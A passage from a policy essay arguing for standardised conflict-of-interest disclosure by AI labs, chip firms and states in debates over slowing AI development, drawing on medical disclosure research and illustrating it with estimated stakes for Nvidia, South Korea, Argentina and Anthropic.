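Campaign groups should also have to file disclosures, because companies tend to shift their spending to where nobody has to report it. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Act II of the Sunshine Act*, warned that a law covering only physicians would encourage drug companies to target other prescribers. Similarly, if only labs and chip firms had to file, they could pay campaign groups to speak for them.

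The threshold for individuals is low because small sums matter almost as much as large ones. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues asked economists and members of the American public how much an author's conflict of interest reduced their trust in a study (*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, 2025). A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced it by 37 percent and a fee of $1 million by 44 percent. Lexchin cites research linking drug company meals worth $20 or less to more prescriptions for the company's drug. A percentage threshold makes more sense for organisations, because a gift of $1 billion would far exceed the budget of most campaign groups but is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

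Access counts as an interest because it can influence a researcher as much as money can. In the same survey, trust fell by 52 percent when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, more than it fell for a $1 million fee. Many safety researchers depend on labs for access to unreleased models. These researchers should disclose who can end that access and whether the lab sees their findings before publication.

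A yearly report alone would miss important changes. For example, Anthropic sold shares to the public between Amodei's two essays on pacing, so its stake in public opinion was different for each essay.

Disclosures need to be checked because many people leave things out of them. Lexchin reports that of 270 American doctors who wrote treatment guidelines published in 2020, 101 declared no financial conflict although companies had paid them. Researchers could discover this because the companies had to report the same payments. A checker could similarly compare a lab's list of suppliers with the suppliers' lists of customers.

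The statements would also give people material for personal attacks. In six experiments reported in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020), disclosing a conflict damaged trust in advisers who gave good advice. Disclosure can also reduce trust in people with nothing to disclose. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, based on a survey of 1,388 adults, links the publication of payments to lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew the doctor had accepted any.

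An economic motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but a disclosure form can't stop critics from treating it as if it did. Huang and Chinese state media already question the labs' motives, though, so a standard statement would at least replace some guesses with figures. It would be fairest if both sides filed at the same time.

### What *Who Can Say No?* asks of labs

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to begin publishing information about its decisions immediately, without waiting for a law or for other labs. They ask for three things:

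- A governance map names the people who can stop a training run, a release or a running AI agent, and those who can override them.
- A register records who made each important decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand, and what happened afterwards.
- Two "clocks" show how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

Each lab would also state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step.

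The proposal's economic provisions mainly cover the people who check the labs, and it would not reveal what a lab earns or would lose in a slowdown. Evaluators would be paid from a common fund, so no lab would pay its own evaluators. They would declare their interests and wait before taking a job at a lab. A separate body would judge the labs' answers and publish its own funding, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent. The proposal's model for disclosure by everyone who asks or answers questions about AI is the British Parliament's register of interests, which dates from 1974. Three of the proposal's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of review it recommends.

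The 20 percent limit requires at least five contributors. If five labs paid equal shares and one withdrew in protest at a judgement, the other four would each have to provide 25 percent, which exceeds the limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking investors to contribute too. But large investors own shares in labs and chip firms, so they are not neutral either.

If the governance map had another column listing the shares each decision-maker owns, readers could see whether the person able to override a safety warning would profit from doing so.

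### Four statements on one form

The statements below show how a single form could work for a chip firm, a chip-making state, a compute-poor state with a possible data-centre deal, and a lab that favours a slowdown. They combine public figures with rough assumptions, and none of the four parties has approved them. Each gives the estimated effect of two rules that bind all labs: a 60-day waiting period between models, and a halving of the compute that labs may use for research.

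| | Nvidia | South Korea | Argentina | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Opposes a common rule | Will not slow down itself | Opposes binding rules | Wants common pacing |
| Sales or exports tied to AI | $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue | Chips: 52% of exports in November | Almost none | $17 billion in quarterly revenue |
| Shareholdings | Stake in Anthropic; owns Hugging Face | Pension fund owns over 7% of both Samsung and SK Hynix | None known | Founders and staff own shares in the company |
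| Customers and investments | Cloud companies and labs; $390 billion owed to suppliers | Makers of accelerators and data centres | OpenAI project worth up to $25 billion, at the stage of a letter of intent | Businesses that use Claude; $895.4 billion of compute commitments |
| Licences, aid or legal relief | Licences for sales to China | US permits for Korean chip factories in China | IMF loans; US currency support agreed in 2025 | Seeks an antitrust waiver |
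| Effect of the waiting period | Loses $1.1 billion a quarter | Loses $1.1 billion a quarter | Close to zero | Loses up to $2.2 billion per model |
| Effect of halving research compute | Loses $0 to $10.8 billion a quarter | Loses $0 to $11.3 billion a quarter, before price changes | Loses $0 to $6.3 billion once | Gains up to $17 billion a quarter at first |

Nvidia's losses come from the earlier formula for lost chip sales. The zero assumes that labs use their spare chips to serve customers.

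The disclosure form should fit on one page, with the largest interests at the top and the details in an annex. Otherwise, Nvidia could hide the important figures in a long document. In medicine, the American database of payments to doctors contains more than 15 million records, and Lexchin reports that speakers at medical conferences show their disclosure slides for a median of two seconds.

The South Korean estimate applies the same formula to three months of exports at November's level, about $189 billion, and assumes that 60 percent of them serve AI. Some of the loss would overlap with Nvidia's, because Nvidia's accelerators contain Korean memory, so adding the two estimates would count that part twice. If the rule also reduced chip prices by 10 percent, South Korea would lose roughly another $18 billion a quarter.

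Nobody can predict that price change reliably, and some stakes, such as Taiwan's security, have no price. The form can still be useful if the party filling it in gives a range, explains the assumption behind each end, and writes "unknown" where necessary. For a stake without a price, the party could report only whether it expects to gain or lose.

South Korea's own institutions have already published almost everything in its statement, which would weaken any objection that a foreign body has no right to question the country's motives. If the government refused to file, an outside body could compile the figures and invite it to reply. The World Trade Organization's secretariat similarly writes regular reports on each member's trade policy, and the member's government submits its own report alongside.

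Publication by an outside party may even be better than self-disclosure. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can pressure people to follow advice they distrust, because they don't want to deprive the adviser of a benefit. In one of their experiments, 84 percent followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52 percent did when they learned of it from someone else. Allies may feel similar pressure when a government tells them how much a slowdown would cost its economy.

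Argentina's stake is small because most of the project's budget would go abroad. If imports made up 75 percent of the budget, as Furman estimates for American data centres, about $6.3 billion would be spent in Argentina, and only if the project went ahead in full. A one-year delay would cost far less than a cancellation, reducing the present value of that spending by about $570 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. Argentina's dependence on American financial support could easily matter more to its government than the data centre, which is why the form includes a question about aid.

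The estimate of Anthropic's loss from the waiting period is based on the assumption that its next model arrives 60 days late and would have raised revenue by 20 percent. Under the stricter rule, Anthropic could gain by serving more customers. In the first half of 2026, it used about a third of its compute to serve customers. Halving the compute used for everything else would free enough to nearly double that service. If customers bought all of the extra capacity at current prices, revenue could rise by up to $17 billion a quarter. The actual gain would be smaller because other labs would also have spare capacity and prices would fall. The gain also might not last once models improved more slowly.

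The common form also lets readers check one company's statement against another's. Anthropic can earn the full $17 billion only if it keeps its chips, and Nvidia loses the full $10.8 billion only if labs order fewer chips. If both companies claimed these full amounts, at least one would be wrong about what labs would do.

### Remedies stronger than disclosure

Barrios and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone can solve the problem, because authors keep the benefits of a conflict of interest while everyone bears the loss of trust. Lexchin prefers to prevent conflicts, for instance by restricting gifts and visits from drug companies. A similar rule for AI could bar members of official panels from owning shares in labs or chip firms. Governments could adopt it without an international agreement.

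Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision, works for individuals but not for states, because a slowdown agreed without the United States, China and the main chip-making states would have little effect. Even among individuals, recusal can exclude the people who know most, since many experts on frontier models have worked for a lab. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, lets experts with conflicts attend its reviews as invited specialists, who may share what they know but do not take part in the final evaluation. A panel on AI could hear engineers from Nvidia and Anthropic on the same terms.

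Another option is to balance a panel with members whose interests conflict. This helps only where the members disagree. Nvidia and Anthropic have different interests in a limit on research but could both profit from more data centres, so a panel with one member from each might overlook the people who live next to the data centres. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead choose members from fields such as safety research, public health, law and investment, and exclude any lab or fund being judged. The investment seat would be hard to fill because, as they also note, the largest funds own shares in nearly every big company.

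The coin experiment showed that listeners can know advice is biased without knowing by how much. Independent estimates would address this weakness. An independent office could calculate each party's stake under the same forms of slowdown, using a method it published beforehand. Medical research suggests that a fixed method reduces bias. Barrios and colleagues report that among observational studies, those with industry sponsors had 22.4 times the odds of a significant result. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, which leave researchers fewer choices.

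Since 1986 the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, an independent, publicly funded institute, has calculated the economic effects of parties' election programmes. Parties take part voluntarily, and voters can compare the results because the institute applies the same methods to every party. A similar office could estimate the economic stakes in AI, but it would need confidential data, such as the terms on which labs can cancel chip orders. Companies already give statistical agencies private figures on the condition that only totals are published, but Nvidia dominates its industry so much that a total would reveal a lot about its own figures. The office might have to publish wide ranges instead and let each company decide whether to release the contracts that would narrow them.
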